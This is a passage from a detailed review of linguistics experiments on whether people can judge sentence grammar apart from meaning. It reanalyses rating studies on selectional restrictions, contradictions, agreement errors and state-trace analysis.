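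Schütze counts his most recent example, a 1990 study by Hiroshi Nagata, as support for Chomsky's distinctions. On a 7-point scale, people rated wrong word categories worst, clashes between verb and object next, and clashes between adjective and noun least bad. All the differences were significant. Nagata did not test wrong complement types, so his study can't show how they compare with broken selectional restrictions.

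The study's abstract is also less encouraging than Schütze's summary. In *Speaker's Sensitivity to Rule Violations in Sentences*, Nagata used factor analysis, which finds groups of items that people rate similarly, to see whether each type of violation formed its own group. Two groups roughly matched the wrong word categories and the adjective–noun clashes, but none matched the verb–object clashes. In another experiment, *On-line Judgments of Grammaticality of Sentences Involving Rule Violations*, Nagata had 13 students judge how sentences continued. They noticed wrong word categories fastest and rated them worst, but the two types of selectional violation did not differ.

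The experiments therefore consistently show that a word of the wrong category is worse than a broken selectional restriction, but their results differ on whether a wrong complement type is worse too. Even a reliable difference between a wrong complement type and a broken selectional restriction would not show where grammar ends, because breaking a minor rule of grammar could lower a rating by the same amount as a moderate penalty for odd meaning.

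### When a figurative reading rescues the sentence

One of Moore's sentences, "College students read many professors", was supposed to break the restriction on what "read" can take as its object. People rated it significantly better than other sentences with the same structure. Moore pointed out that students can read a professor as they read Plato, or can easily "read" a professor whose neuroses are transparent enough.

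He offered this explanation after seeing the ratings, but it is believable, because sentences of this kind are common in everyday speech. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes* (2025), by the philosopher Ofra Magidor, gives the example of a waiter who says "The ham sandwich left without paying" about the customer who ordered it. The average rating for a set of selectional violations will therefore depend partly on how many of them suggest a second meaning.

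Even if readers can make sense of the sentence, that doesn't settle whether it was grammatical. Someone who agrees with Chomsky can say that it breaks a rule and readers understand it by analogy, while someone who disagrees can say that it was grammatical all along and only needed a sensible interpretation.

### Do the restrictions belong to grammar?

Chomsky's best argument was that syntax needs the relevant features anyway. "The book who you read was a best seller" is easy to understand but clearly wrong, so the rules for "who" and "which" must distinguish people from things. Syntax can then use the same distinction to exclude "Sincerity may admire the boy". He also noted that English allows "a very frightening person" but not "a very walking person". In his analysis, the verbs that can be used like "frightening" are those that allow an abstract subject and require an animate object, so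 a rule of syntax has to refer to the selectional restriction itself.

Magidor replies that the argument covers only a few very general features. Hebrew has one verb for picking grapes and another for putting on socks, and using the first for dates or the second for gloves sounds as odd as saying that sincerity admires someone. To exclude these sentences, Hebrew syntax would need the features "grape" and "sock", which no other rule of syntax uses. The argument from "who" and "which" is also open to dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Category Mistakes* mention that some semanticists think "who" merely presupposes a person, in which case the error isn't syntactic.

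I find no equally good answer to the argument from context.

"That is green" sounds normal when the speaker means a pen and absurd when the speaker means the number two. The words and their arrangement are the same both times, so syntax can't explain the difference. "The priest is pregnant" sounds odd only to people who assume that all priests are men, so whether it seems to break a restriction depends on a belief about the world.

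Another argument concerns reported speech. "John said that the number two is green" is a good sentence, while "John said that rides boy the on" is not. Chomsky had considered similar examples in 1965. He accepted that "It is nonsense to speak of frightening sincerity" sounds fine, but he thought the same of "It is nonsense to speak of elapsing a book", which contains an undisputed error of complement type. If he was right, a phrase can sound fine inside a longer sentence without being grammatical. But he relied on his own judgement of the example and regarded the question as open. He even suggested that linguists could move selectional restrictions out of syntax without much damage to the rest of his theory.

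The argument for keeping a limit on centre-embedding out of the grammar applies here too. People know that slogans have no beliefs, so they would find Moore's sentence odd even if no grammatical rule excluded it.

But a restriction can lie outside syntax without being knowledge of the world. English speakers know as much about grapes and dates as Hebrew speakers do, but they don't know the Hebrew verb. Magidor thinks most linguists today probably regard sentences like "The number two is blue" as grammatical but meaningless. On that view, the sentence doesn't describe any situation, so the problem can't be that the situation is unlikely.

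Studies of reading give some support for separating selectional restrictions from other knowledge. *Effects of world knowledge on the prediction of upcoming verbs* summarises an eye-tracking experiment by Warren and McConnell, who compared sentences in which a man used a strainer to drain thin spaghetti, a blow-dryer to dry it, or a photo to blackmail it. The blackmail sentence immediately made readers look longer at the word "spaghetti", but the effect of the strange but possible blow-dryer sentence came somewhat later. Warren and McConnell concluded that readers give selectional restrictions priority over other knowledge. However, other experiments have found that knowledge of typical events also affects reading quickly.

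Recordings of brain activity also suggest that a broken selectional restriction is more than extreme implausibility. According to *Dissociating predictability, plausibility and possibility of sentence continuations in reading*, one study found a distinctive response 700 to 900 milliseconds after a word that broke a restriction, but not after a word that made the sentence merely implausible. One proposed explanation is that readers respond this way when they can't construct any overall meaning for the sentence. These results don't show that a broken restriction is an error of syntax. In the ratings that Häussler and Juzek collected, such violations seemed to lower ratings of sense more than ratings of syntax, which also suggests that the problem is more one of meaning.

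### How the choice changes the evidence

The same low rating for "Catchy slogans believe unwary citizens" supports a different conclusion on each view.

| Source of the restriction | Is the sentence grammatical? | What the low rating shows |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | no | people noticed a grammatical error |
| Word meaning | yes | the meanings of the words affected the rating |
| Knowledge of the world | yes | implausibility affected the rating |

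The choice of view also affects how to interpret the early questionnaires. On the syntactic view, Maclay and Sleator's students were right to reject nonsense like the sentence about green ideas. Participants who are told to judge only structure and still reject the sentence about slogans have followed the instructions on the syntactic view, but not on the other two. Benchmark labellers also have to choose a view, because the label determines whether a language model earns credit for preferring "Unwary citizens believe catchy slogans".

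Experimenters measuring the effect of plausibility can avoid the dispute by using sentences about unlikely but possible events. Nobody doubts that "The man used a blow-dryer to dry the thin spaghetti" is grammatical. If people rate it lower than a sentence about a strainer that matches it in structure, length and word frequency, the difference can't be due to a broken rule.

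## Two studies that had the same sentences rated for grammar and for meaning

Tom Juzek and Jana Häussler started from a puzzling result in their earlier work with Thomas Wasow. The three had asked people without training in linguistics to rate 100 example sentences from the journal *Linguistic Inquiry* on a 7-point scale. Half had an asterisk in the original article, meaning ungrammatical, and half had no mark. Every article also used a milder mark, such as a question mark, for doubtful cases, so the linguists who chose an asterisk presumably thought the sentence was plainly bad. Yet 43 of the 100 sentences got average ratings between 3 and 5, and about three quarters of those had an asterisk.

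Juzek and Häussler (2019), in *Semantic Influences on Syntactic Acceptability Ratings*, considered whether plausibility could explain this. If people give an ungrammatical sentence some credit for making sense, its rating could rise from the bottom of the scale to the middle. They also asked whether people rate a grammatical sentence lower for being nonsense when told to ignore meaning.

### Lawyers, bachelors and a falling safe

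They wrote 32 test sentences, each in four versions. "My sister Jane is married to a lawyer" has nothing wrong with it. Changing "is" to "are" adds an agreement error, changing "lawyer" to "bachelor" adds a contradiction, and the fourth version has both. Half of the sentences used contradictions like this one. In the other half, the nonsense came from a verb that clashed with a phrase about duration, as in "The two removers were dropping the safe for ten minutes", where the sensible version had "inspecting". Dropping a safe takes an instant, so nobody can spend ten minutes doing it.

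Thirty-seven speakers of British English rated how natural the sentences were grammatically. The experimenters told them not to be bothered by meaning and gave two examples. "Jack did his job goodly" was meaningful but not fully grammatical, while "The storm intentionally broke the window" was fully grammatical but implausible. Labels at the ends of the scale reminded people of the task throughout. Another 37 people, told to ignore grammar, rated how meaningful or plausible the same sentences were.

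| Version | Contradictions: grammar rating | Contradictions: meaning rating | "For" clashes: grammar rating | "For" clashes: meaning rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical, sensible | 5.80 | 5.67 | 5.91 | 5.87 |
| Grammatical, nonsense | 4.99 | 3.00 | 4.10 | 3.98 |
| Agreement error, sensible | 2.66 | 5.24 | 2.83 | 5.09 |
| Agreement error, nonsense | 2.36 | 2.99 | 2.61 | 3.33 |

In the grammar task, a contradiction lowered the rating of a grammatical sentence by 0.81 points (from 5.80 to 4.99), and a clash with a "for" phrase lowered it by 1.81 (from 5.91 to 4.10). An agreement error lowered the rating of a sensible sentence by about 3.1 points in both sets. The contradiction therefore had about a quarter of the effect of an obvious grammatical error, and the clash about three fifths, even though people knew they should ignore both kinds of nonsense.

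The statistical evidence for the contradiction penalty is weak. The p-value was .03, which means that a difference at least this large would occur about 3% of the time if contradictions had no effect. That is below the usual limit of .05 but above the limit of .025 that Juzek and Häussler report after a Bonferroni correction. The correction lowers the limit because running several tests makes a chance difference more likely.

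The penalty for "for" clashes easily meets the corrected limit (p < .001), but linguists disagree about whether those sentences are grammatical. Some mark them with an asterisk, as ungrammatical, and others with #, as odd in meaning. If the clash is a grammatical error, people were right to rate those sentences lower. The penalty that clearly comes from meaning misses the corrected limit.

The paper gives the average for grammatical sentences with a "for" clash as 4.10 in a table but 4.17 in the text. The text may be right, because its average for both kinds of grammatical nonsense, 4.58, is exactly halfway between 4.99 and 4.17. The penalty would then be 1.74 instead of 1.81, which changes nothing important.

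In the meaning task, nonsense lowered ratings the most. A contradiction lowered the ratings of grammatical sentences by 2.67 points, and a "for" clash lowered them by 1.89. Agreement errors lowered the ratings of sensible sentences by only 0.43 and 0.78 points, and neither drop was statistically significant at the corrected threshold.

The grammar and meaning ratings correlated only weakly across the test sentences (r = .33, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). The correlation was .22 for the contradictions and .48 for the "for" clashes. Juzek and Häussler take the weak overall correlation as evidence that people could largely tell the two tasks apart. But the design itself would favour a low correlation, because it paired each kind of grammar equally often with sense and nonsense. If people had separated grammar and meaning perfectly, the correlation should have been close to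 zero, so .33 suggests that they mixed them to some extent.

The averages in the table are better evidence that people rate grammar and meaning separately. Sentences like "My sister Jane is married to a bachelor" scored 2.3 points higher on grammar than sentences like "My sister Jane are married to a lawyer", but 2.2 points lower on meaning. This is the reversal that would refute claim (c), that people judge grammar and meaning by one overall sense of how good a sentence is. Juzek and Häussler report no test of this comparison, but both differences are larger than the highly significant penalty for "for" clashes.

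### Can good sense rescue a bad sentence?

Among the sentences with an agreement error, the sensible versions scored slightly higher on grammar than the nonsensical ones, by 0.30 points for contradictions and 0.22 for "for" clashes, but neither difference was significant. Juzek and Häussler reported no sign that plausibility raises the ratings of ungrammatical sentences, and concluded that it could explain only a small part of why so many ratings fall in the middle of the scale.

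They were more cautious about the opposite conclusion, that nonsense does not lower the ratings of ungrammatical sentences. Agreement errors are easy to spot and had already brought the ratings close to the bottom, so there may have been a floor effect. A floor effect is a good explanation for the "for" clashes, because taking the full 1.81 points off 2.83 would leave 1.02, an average that would require nearly everyone to choose the lowest rating. It is less convincing for the contradictions, because taking 0.81 off 2.66 would leave 1.85, which is low but possible.

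A floor effect can't hide a rescue in the same way, because a sensible sentence rated 2.66 has plenty of room to rise. But the experiment was too small to rule one out. The test results imply that the 0.30-point advantage has a standard error (a measure of its uncertainty) of about 0.24, so the data are compatible with anything from a slight disadvantage to an advantage of nearly 0.8 points.

A rescue is also hard to identify. If ungrammatical sentences that make sense score higher than ones that don't, either sense has raised the first group's ratings or nonsense has lowered the second's. Juzek and Häussler acknowledge that these two effects would look almost the same. Telling them apart would require a third version whose content neither raises nor lowers ratings, and it isn't obvious what that would be.

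Agreement errors may be the wrong place to look for an effect of plausibility on ratings. Everyone can tell what "My sister Jane are married to a lawyer" is supposed to mean, so a plausible message can add little. Juzek and Häussler contrast such errors with "Guess who Bill arrived after Mary said that John saw", where a reader has to work hard to find any meaning. A helpful message might make more difference there, as it apparently does for "More students have been to Russia than I have".

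Two other experiments hint at a way around the problem. In the first, *Verbing nouns and nouning verbs* (Fromont, Steinhauer and Royle, 2020), 36 speakers of Quebec French read short passages one word at a time while electrodes recorded their brain activity. One passage described two women going to a swamp with a friend and then removing a toad. Another had the same opening, but the women then dared to tackle him, which would have fitted a passage about hockey. That continuation was normal by itself and odd only after the swamp opening. To create grammatical errors, the experimenters swapped the nouns and verbs, producing the French equivalent of "They remove the to-tackle".

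People rated each passage from 1 (totally acceptable) to 5 (totally unacceptable). The averages were 2.02 for correct passages, 3.09 for odd content, 3.71 for a grammatical error and 3.93 for both. Odd content worsened the average rating by 1.07 points when the grammar was correct but by only 0.22 when it was not. The smaller difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

The end of the scale probably doesn't explain all of this. The average of 3.93 was still about a point from the worst possible rating, and the statistical model Fromont and colleagues used doesn't require the points on the scale to be equally far apart. The brain recordings also make it unlikely that people had overlooked the odd content. About 0.4 seconds after a word that doesn't fit its context, recordings usually show a response called the N400. When a word was wrong in both grammar and meaning, the effects of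 the two defects on this response added up. People apparently noticed the odd meaning in an ungrammatical sentence but hardly changed their rating because of it, perhaps because they saw no reason to mark down a sentence they had already decided to reject. Moore and Biederman's participants, however, had given worse ratings to sentences with two defects than to sentences with one.

In the second experiment, from *The relationship between linguistic and non-linguistic cognitive control skills in bilingual children* (Buac and Kaushanskaya, 2014), children aged about eight had to apply a "Word Rule", checking that no word was wrong or missing, and ignore a "Meaning Rule" about the whole idea of the sentence. They practised on 24 sentences, with an explanation after each mistake, before judging 48 new ones. Buac and Kaushanskaya report how often the children were right, and we can use this to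 calculate how often the children accepted each kind of sentence.

| Example | Accepted by 46 monolingual children | Accepted by 39 bilingual children |
|---|---|---|
| Dora is sliding down the red slide | 95% | 87% |
| The pillow talks to itself every night | 92% | 79% |
| Yesterday, the baby cry all night long | 16% | 39% |
| The car is sit on the house | 12% | 32% |

Both groups accepted ungrammatical sentences more often when the sentences made sense, and rejected grammatical sentences more often when the sentences didn't. All four differences were significant. Monolingual children who were better at ignoring distracting arrows in a separate test also did better when grammar and meaning conflicted (91% correct against 85%). This fits Bialystok's suggestion that ignoring meaning takes attention, but the bilingual children didn't show this link. They came from poorer families on average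 and knew less English, so it isn't clear that being bilingual explains the difference.

Signal detection theory offers a way to ask whether sense affected the children's ability to tell good sentences from bad ones or only their willingness to say yes. It measures that ability as

d′ = z(proportion of good sentences accepted) − z(proportion of bad sentences accepted)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve. *The Application of Signal Detection Theory to Acceptability Judgments* predicts that if plausibility works independently of acceptability, it should make people more willing to accept both kinds of sentence but leave d′ unchanged. Calculated from the acceptance rates, d′ is 2.64 for sensible sentences and 2.58 for nonsense among the monolingual children, and 1.41 and 1.27 among the bilingual children. In both groups, sensible content seems mainly to have made children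 more willing to say yes.

These are rough figures from group averages. The sensible and nonsensical sentences also contained different errors, so the missing "-ed" in "the baby cry" may have been harder to hear than the mistake in "is sit". The two adult experiments give better evidence because their sentences were matched. In them, ungrammatical sentences with sensible content were rated 0.22 to 0.30 points better, or about a twentieth of the scale. None of these differences was significant, but all were in the same direction. A small improvement therefore looks more likely than none, though it is far too small to move a sentence from the bottom of the scale to the middle.

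### The larger study of 2021

Häussler and Juzek tested more kinds of defect two years later. They again had one group rate grammar and another rate meaning, using the same examples in the instructions and the same labels on the scale. After exclusions, 78 people remained in the grammar task and 79 in the meaning task.

The new study covered four defects, with eight pairs of sentences for each. Two were contradictions and "for" clashes, and some of the sentences for these came from 2019. The third was a broken selectional restriction, as in "My dog reassured the old waterbottle and went to sleep", where the good version had "buried" instead of "reassured". The fourth was a *resumptive pronoun*, a pronoun where standard English leaves a gap, such as "her" in "this is the girl that John likes her". Such sentences are easy to understand, so they served as the clear case of a grammatical defect.

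Each person saw one sentence from every pair. The 32 fillers ranged from normal sentences such as "The winter is very harsh in the North" to strings such as "Backers must continue much planets for they become hairy".

The table gives the drop from the good version to the defective one, as estimated by the study's statistical model. The model estimates the drop for contradictions directly and each of the other drops as a difference from it. For example, the drop for selectional restrictions in the grammar task is 0.98 + 0.55 = 1.53.

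| Defect | Drop in grammar rating | Drop in meaning rating |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 0.98 | 3.69 |
| Broken selectional restriction | 1.53 | 3.06 |
| "For" clash | 1.68 | 2.43 |
| Resumptive pronoun | 2.82 | 1.38 |

Contradictions lowered grammar ratings by 0.98 (p < .001), although Häussler and Juzek had expected them to have no effect. The other three defects lowered grammar ratings by significantly more. A sentence with a broken selectional restriction still averaged about 4.5, so people didn't treat it as they would an agreement error. They marked it down twice as much for meaning as for grammar.

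The p-values may exaggerate how certain these results are. The published model allows average ratings to vary across people and sentence pairs, but doesn't seem to allow the effect of a defect to vary across them. With only eight pairs for each defect, one or two unusual pairs could have had a large influence.

Grammatical defects affected meaning ratings too. People rated sentences with a resumptive pronoun 1.38 points lower for meaning than the good versions, although the intended message was clear. Häussler and Juzek call this "syntactic drag", and the effect of odd meaning on grammar ratings "semantic drag". They suggest that people may have judged how natural a sentence was overall. Alternatively, the faulty grammar may have made the sentence harder to process, leaving people less sure what it meant.

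The resumptive pronouns give a little support to the second explanation. In half of the pairs, the pronoun was an object, as in "the girl that John likes her", and it lowered grammar ratings by 3.12 points and meaning ratings by 1.80. In the other half, it was a subject, as in "That's the girl that I don't know what she did", and it lowered them by 2.02 and 0.94. The sentences that people found less grammatical also seemed less meaningful, but people judging overall naturalness would have produced the same pattern. The two grammar drops average about 2.6 points, somewhat less than the model's 2.82.

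Unlike the 2019 experiment, this one had no test sentences that were both ungrammatical and nonsensical. It therefore can't show whether nonsense matters less in an ungrammatical sentence, or whether making sense can make an ungrammatical sentence more acceptable.

### Why the correlation rose from .33 to .78

In Häussler and Juzek's 2021 study, the sentences' average grammar and meaning ratings had a correlation of .78. To estimate the correlation to expect, they had coded each sentence from 0 to 1 for how good its grammar and its meaning were meant to be, and these codes had a correlation of −0.04. They concluded that people had struggled to keep the two tasks apart, though not so much that the results were uninterpretable. In 2019 they had concluded that people could mostly keep them apart.

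The results of the two studies are closer than these conclusions suggest. In the grammar task, the penalty for contradictions was 0.81 in 2019 and 0.98 in 2021, and the penalty for "for" clashes went from 1.81 to 1.68. The studies differed mostly in their set of sentences and the precision of their averages.

The 2021 correlation included the fillers, some of which were so garbled that it is hard to see how anyone could have rated their meaning highly. Häussler and Juzek counted "Historians wondering what cause is disappear civilization" as fully meaningful because they assessed its meaning as if the grammar had been repaired. A reader who can't repair it has good reason to rate it low on both scales. The 2019 correlation covered only the test sentences, whose sole grammatical defect was an agreement error that left the message intact.

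Hardly any sentences in the 2021 study were rated low for grammar and high for meaning, while some were rated low for meaning and fairly high for grammar. People could recognise the structure of a nonsensical sentence more easily than they could make sense of an ungrammatical one.

Random variation may also have weakened the earlier correlation. The 37 people in each 2019 task were spread over four versions of every sentence, so each version had only about nine ratings per task, compared with about 39 in 2021. Averages of nine ratings vary more by chance, which tends to hide a relation between them.

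### How large the penalty is in other experiments

The next table compares how much odd meaning lowered the ratings of grammatical sentences. The last column divides the drop by the scale's range, which is 6 points on a 7-point scale and 4 on a 5-point scale.

| Study | Source of the oddity | Instruction to ignore meaning | Drop | Share of scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juzek and Häussler, 2019 | contradiction | yes | 0.81 | 14% |
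| Juzek and Häussler, 2019 | "for" clash | yes | 1.81 | 30% |
| Häussler and Juzek, 2021 | contradiction | yes | 0.98 | 16% |
| Häussler and Juzek, 2021 | selectional restriction | yes | 1.53 | 26% |
| Häussler and Juzek, 2021 | "for" clash | yes | 1.68 | 28% |
| Fromont and colleagues, 2020 | mismatch with the previous sentence | none reported | 1.07 | 27% |

The French result is useful because grammar can't explain it. "They dare to tackle him" is a normal sentence about a possible event, and the experimenters made it odd by changing only the sentence before it. Its rating still fell by about as large a share of the scale as the ratings of sentences with a broken selectional restriction. But people were rating acceptability in general, so they may have thought they should consider the context.

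Even a sentence that makes sense can get a lower rating if it seems odd partway through. Kizach, Nyvad and Christensen (2013), in *Structure before Meaning*, compared Danish questions such as "Which language has the student learnt to speak?" and "Which drain has the student learnt to clean?" Someone who has read the second question only as far as "learnt" may briefly think that the student has learnt a drain. The 45 participants rated the first kind 6.3 out of 7 on average and the second kind 5.8. The difference was only just significant after correction.

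In a second experiment, 60 people built similar questions word by word, each time choosing the word that could come next. They took longer to choose the verb when the question began with something that didn't suit it. This supports the idea that the oddity arises while people are still working out the sentence, one of the two routes Schütze's model allows. If so, telling people to ignore meaning might not remove the whole penalty, because the finished question would contain no nonsense for them to disregard. But the ratings may also reflect how natural the finished questions were. The researchers removed questions whose final meaning was unnatural, but did not report that the remaining pairs were equally natural.

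The same experiment also included outright nonsense. Fillers such as "The driver smoked a nice bicycle" scored about 5.3 points below fillers such as "The woman loved dark chocolate", which is nearly the whole scale. Kizach and colleagues mention no instruction to ignore meaning. However, comparing this drop with the 1.53 points for selectional restrictions in 2021 doesn't show that the instruction made the difference, because the sensible and nonsensical fillers weren't matched, and the researchers had chosen the nonsensical ones because people in earlier studies had found them unacceptable.

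### What the ratings show about the first two claims

The experiments support claim (a), that implausibility shifts ratings. For a grammatical sentence, the penalty is usually between one and two points on a 7-point scale. That is too small to make a contradiction look like an agreement error, since even the contradictions averaged about 5 while the agreement errors stayed below 3. But it could easily hide a subtler grammatical difference or be mistaken for one. If two sentence types differed by one point and one of them described stranger events, a linguist could not tell from the ratings alone what had caused the difference.

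The penalty also depends on how grammatical the sentence is, so subtracting a fixed amount won't remove it. In the 2019 sentences with a "for" clash, an agreement error lowered ratings by 3.08 points when the rest of the sentence made sense and by 1.49 when it didn't. Testing agreement only in nonsensical sentences would have made the error look about half as serious.

However, most of this evidence concerns situations that are impossible or make no sense. Neither of Juzek and Häussler's studies systematically compared likely events, such as draining spaghetti with a strainer, with merely unlikely ones, such as drying it with a blow-dryer. The penalty for unlikely events is probably smaller, but their results don't show how small.

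The evidence for claim (b), that people cannot set meaning aside even when asked, is good but less complete. A critic could object that "for" clashes and broken selectional restrictions are grammatical errors, so people who marked them down were following the instructions. This objection is weakened by an example in those instructions, where the experimenters described "The storm intentionally broke the window" as fully grammatical. A storm can't intend anything, just as a dog can't reassure a water bottle, so people who applied the example consistently would have given the water bottle sentence full marks for grammar.

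The objection doesn't apply to the contradictions, because nobody thinks a rule of English grammar forbids saying that a woman is married to a bachelor. Yet such sentences were rated 0.81 points lower in one study and 0.98 points lower in the other. The first difference is not statistically significant after correction, but the second is about the same size and comes from twice as many people.

The average grammar rating can drop by a point even if most people ignore the contradiction. If four people in five had ignored it and given 5.80, and the fifth had given 1.75, the average would have been the 4.99 that Juzek and Häussler found in 2019. They noticed that ratings of grammatical nonsense varied more than ratings of ordinary sentences, which would fit this explanation. Their 2021 results would fit it too. Häussler and Juzek plotted medians, the middle ratings when all are put in order,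 and saw no substantial grammar penalty for contradictions, although the model estimates a drop of nearly a point. A few very low ratings affect an average much more than a median. They have published the individual ratings, so somebody could check whether the drop comes from a minority who can't ignore a contradiction.

Neither study tested trained linguists, who may be better at keeping grammar and meaning apart. The studies also had no comparison group that rated the same sentences without being told to ignore meaning, so we don't know whether that instruction changed the size of the penalty.

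## Instructions to judge structure only, and interviews about ratings

Juzek and Häussler's results don't show how much their instruction to ignore meaning affected the ratings. To find out, an experimenter would have to test the same sentences with different instructions.

Wayne Cowart (1997) also tested whether instructions change how people rate sentences, though he did not use nonsense. He used sentences like "Who do you think left?", which most English speakers accept, and "Who do you think that left?", which most do not. According to Schoenmakers (2023), in *Linguistic judgments in 3D*, Cowart let some participants judge the sentences on any grounds except schoolbook rules. To make the others examine the structure carefully, he brought up English professors marking term papers. The pattern of ratings barely changed, so Cowart concluded that people are poor at changing their criteria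 on purpose.

Schütze discusses the result in *Task-Related Factors in Grammaticality Judgments*, a chapter of his book. He suggests that people may have only one way of judging a sentence and will use it whatever the instructions are. But he advises care, because instructions could matter for some types of sentence and not for others. Cowart's sentences don't rule that out. "Who do you think that left?" means the same with or without "that", so there was no effect of meaning for an instruction to remove.

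### When the question changes the answer

Later experiments found sentences whose ratings depend on the question asked. Some German speakers say the equivalent of "Hans did read well", with an extra "do" that schools condemn. According to Schoenmakers, Ralf Vogel had people rate sentences with such condemned forms in three ways. The average score was 18.7% for beauty, 24.5% for following the norm and 36.1% for being possible in German. The forms evidently scored highest on possibility because people knew that others talk this way.

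Schoenmakers ran a similar experiment in Dutch, with separate groups rating how acceptable, how probable or how beautiful the sentences were. The choice of scale again affected the ratings of forms that school rules condemn, such as "hun" ("them") used as a subject. He also tested two word orders that no school rule forbids, the equivalents of "Jan has the book probably read" and "Jan has probably the book read". Their ratings were higher or lower depending on the question, but the differences between the versions stayed the same, so a linguist comparing two versions would have reached the same conclusion from any of the three scales.

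People who are given several rating scales may use them in much the same way. In a survey by Bennis and Hinskens, 1,515 Dutch volunteers rated ten non-standard constructions on four scales. Their ratings on three of these (good or bad Dutch, ugly or beautiful, and sloppy or diligent) were nearly interchangeable. Only the scale from dialect to standard language seemed to measure something else. This is a reason to be cautious about Schütze's idea of giving people extra scales for their other objections.

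One possible reason for the difference between condemned forms and word order is that people know what is wrong with a condemned form. They learned the rule at school and can decide whether to apply it. Anyone can also say what is wrong with nonsense, such as a woman being married to a bachelor, so an instruction to ignore meaning might work better than Cowart's instructions did. It did not work completely in 2019 or 2021, when contradictions still lowered a sentence's rating by almost a point.

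### Rating the same sentences as acceptable and as grammatical

*In Search of the Factors Behind Naive Sentence Judgments* (Langsford, Stephens and colleagues, 2019) is the most direct attempt to get ratings of structure from untrained people. From a pool of 433 sentences, each participant rated 30 for acceptability and a different 30 for grammaticality, in random order. Each sentence received about 13 ratings of each kind.

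The instructions avoided most of the faults of the early questionnaires. They used Chomsky's sentence about green ideas to separate structure from everything else. They defined a grammatical sentence as one that "follows the rules", even if it was badly written, unclear or senseless, and explained that a single small error made a sentence ungrammatical. They defined an acceptable sentence as one that sounded good or natural. People had to pass a two-question quiz on these definitions before they could start, and anyone who failed went back to the beginning of the instructions.

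Langsford and colleagues recruited 324 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and kept 189. The most common reason for exclusion was failing a check in the grammaticality block, where people had to give "Him would have been fired" one of the two lowest answers and "Sarah expected to get a good grade" one of the two highest. A third of the recruits failed it. Some were probably careless, but others may have misunderstood the task despite the quiz. The remaining 189 were therefore likely to be better than average at following the instructions, which might have less effect on an unfiltered group.

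The researchers chose sentences whose grammaticality and acceptability are supposed to differ. Some were centre-embedded, either complete or with one verb phrase missing. Others had agreement errors, as in "The key to the cabinets are on the table", where the verb agrees with the nearer noun and the mistake is easy to miss. Others were comparative illusions, like the sentence about Russia, or contained "ever" without a suitable negative word. The last group, from *Linguistic Inquiry*, contained 60 examples that linguists had treated as good but ordinary people had rated below the median, and 20 with the opposite pattern.

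The table shows average ratings for ten of the fifteen types, on a scale from 0 to 5.

| Sentence type | Linguists' verdict | Acceptability | Grammaticality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct agreement, singular | good | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Agreement error, plural–singular | bad | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| Agreement error, singular–plural | bad | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Full centre-embedding | good | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Centre-embedding, second verb phrase missing | bad | 1.8 | 2.2 |
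| Comparative illusion | bad | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Well-formed comparison | good | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| "Ever" with no negative word | bad | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Journal examples that people rated low | good | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Journal examples that people rated high | bad | 4.1 | 4.2 |

When the question was about grammar, people were stricter about agreement errors, by 0.8 and 0.6 points, and more lenient about full centre-embeddings, by 0.4 points. All three shifts were significant (p < .001), but the tests seem to treat every rating as independent, even though each person gave many. Because the shifts go in opposite directions, people can't simply have become stricter or more lenient overall.

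They also gave more extreme answers in the grammaticality block, where 48% of responses were at one end of the scale or the other, against 31% in the acceptability block. The labels may explain part of this difference. The grammaticality scale ran from "Definitely not grammatical" to "Definitely grammatical", so it measured confidence, while the acceptability scale ran from "Highly unacceptable" to "Highly acceptable". Someone may be certain that a dull sentence is grammatical without finding it highly acceptable.

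Langsford and colleagues observe that the new question moved ratings towards experts' verdicts. This is true for agreement, where the gap between correct sentences and errors grew from about 1.4 points to about 2.3. But the results for centre-embedded sentences are less encouraging, because all four versions rose by 0.3 or 0.4 points, including the three ungrammatical ones. The version without its second verb phrase still scored higher than the complete sentence, even when people rated grammaticality. Comparative illusions also rose by 0.3 points, as much as the well-formed comparisons did.

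The instruction to judge structure only seems to have made people mark down errors that they could spot but might otherwise have forgiven. It did not help them notice errors they had missed or follow sentences that were too hard for them. It also did not settle the disagreements between the public and linguists over the journal examples, whose ratings hardly moved. If those disagreements had arisen only because experimenters asked about acceptability, asking about grammar should have reduced them.

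### Does a different rating mean a different quality?

The shifts show that the question affects the answer, but people could still be consulting the same impression of the sentence both times. A thermometer in Celsius and one in Fahrenheit give different numbers for the same temperature, and both put a set of rooms in the same order. State-trace analysis applies this idea to ratings. If a single quality q lies behind both kinds of rating, and more of it always means a higher average, then for any two sentence types i and j:

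if acceptability(i) > acceptability(j), then grammaticality(i) > grammaticality(j)

The two scales don't have to be related by a straight line. One can be stretched in the middle and squeezed at the ends, provided the order stays the same. The analysis has four steps:

1. Plot each sentence type as a point, with its average acceptability on one axis and its average grammaticality on the other.
2. Look for reversals, where one type is ahead of another on the first scale and behind it on the second.
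3. Adjust the averages as little as possible until both scales give the same order, and measure how much adjustment this took.
4. Simulate many experiments in which the order really is the same and the reversals come only from random variation. The p-value is the share of simulations that need more adjustment than the real data.

Some sentence types in the table change order between the two ratings. Full centre-embeddings score below the sentences with a stray "ever" for acceptability (1.4 against 1.6) but above them for grammaticality (1.8 against 1.4). Across all fifteen types, however, random variation could easily produce reversals this large (p = 0.18), so Langsford and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that both ratings reflect a single underlying quality.

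The experiment's failure to find a second quality is not evidence that there is only one, because the experiment may have been unable to detect another. Simulations by Langsford and colleagues suggest that detection would have been hard. They simulated 315 experiments in which two different properties produced the two ratings. The analysis usually detected the difference when the correlation between the properties was below 0.9, but often missed it when the correlation was higher. In the real experiment, the fifteen pairs of published averages have a correlation of about 0.95, so two distinct but closely related qualities could easily have gone undetected. Langsford and colleagues warn that the simulations may not reflect the true power of their design, and that other types of sentence might have given a different result.

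One comparison in the table suggests a second quality. Comparative illusions and singular–plural agreement errors both scored 3.0 for acceptability, but the illusions scored 0.9 points higher for grammaticality. A single quality can produce this difference only if grammaticality ratings rise very steeply around that level of acceptability. That is possible, and the plotted points form an S-shaped curve. The difference would also be expected if people asked about grammar were looking for a particular kind of mistake, which they found in the agreement errors but not in the illusions.

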